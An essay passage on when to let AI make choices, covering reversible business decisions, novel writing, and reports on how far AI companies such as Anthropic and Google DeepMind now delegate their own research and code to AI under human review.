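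A company deciding whether to build a factory may gain more by making the commitment reversible than by choosing more accurately. Suppose the factory is equally likely to gain $12 million or lose $10 million. Building it at once is worth $1 million on average. A $1 million pilot that reliably revealed the outcome would raise that to $5 million, after paying for the pilot, because the company would build only in the good case. Real pilots reveal less, but even a partial answer brings the company closer to being able to test AI's advice.

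The people who choose the factory will also spend years making it work. A board that has merely approved an AI's plan may be slow to defend it if the first year goes badly. Athey and colleagues' model leaves this out because it covers only effort before a decision.

### An author's own novel

Letting AI choose among alternatives would spare novelists little work they want to avoid, because they set the standard themselves and reading the alternatives is part of writing the book. This is true even though their choices, like those about the adverts, are quick to judge and easy to reverse. Novelists can tell by rereading a chapter whether it works for them, and can restore a deleted one in seconds.

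The author should therefore supply the central idea and make the choices. AI can ask questions, point out that a character's eyes have changed colour or suggest ten ways to continue a stalled scene. Even this help has a drawback, since stories written with AI's suggestions tend to resemble one another.

The right division of roles depends on what the author wants. Someone who writes a thriller every three months for a known readership may care mostly about sales, and could let AI choose between plots. A novelist who wants control over every sentence might still let software test two versions of the book's online advert.

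### What AI companies do now

AI companies have begun giving part of their own research to AI. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives that figure for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it has the weakness of any AI judgement of AI work.

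Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because a single human correction may be enough to put a code change among DeepMind's 88%, while Claude could "lead" a project that people corrected several times.

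Reviewing code now takes up more of developers' work. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's developers review the code AI generates. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, found that her team's bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it.

People have also kept more of the decisions about what to do than about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. People with more expertise in the subject got more work from Claude per instruction, so their knowledge still mattered when they no longer wrote the code.

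### Will selection pass to AI too?

One view is that choosing among options will shift to AI, as generating them did. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article is unclear about whether the score measures how often Claude's choice was better, which would mean it had moved ahead of the researchers at these points, or how often it matched theirs, which would mean it had only learned to choose as they do.

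Bots are rapidly catching up with professional forecasters, which supports the same view. So does a November 2026 statement by Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, is a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But AI can speed up research a great deal without choosing its direction. According to Globaia's summary, the independent evaluator METR inspected Anthropic between August and October 2026 and found that AI sped up the work mainly by helping researchers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

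Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's tests are consistent with this gap, since leading models still struggled to pick out the key findings in their own research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

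The two views conflict more over strategy than over adverts. Kapoor and colleagues' argument allows for AI to take over choices that somebody can score quickly, and Claude's improvement at choosing research steps may be of this kind, because an experiment on a model often produces a result within days. The views differ on whether skill learned on such choices carries over to choices without a score. Catalini and colleagues expect the boundary to move whenever somebody finds a way to measure what used to require judgement. For a product idea, that might be a cheap early test that predicts sales. For the factory, the measure would have to predict a result years away, and the company would still have to wait those years to learn whether the prediction was any good.
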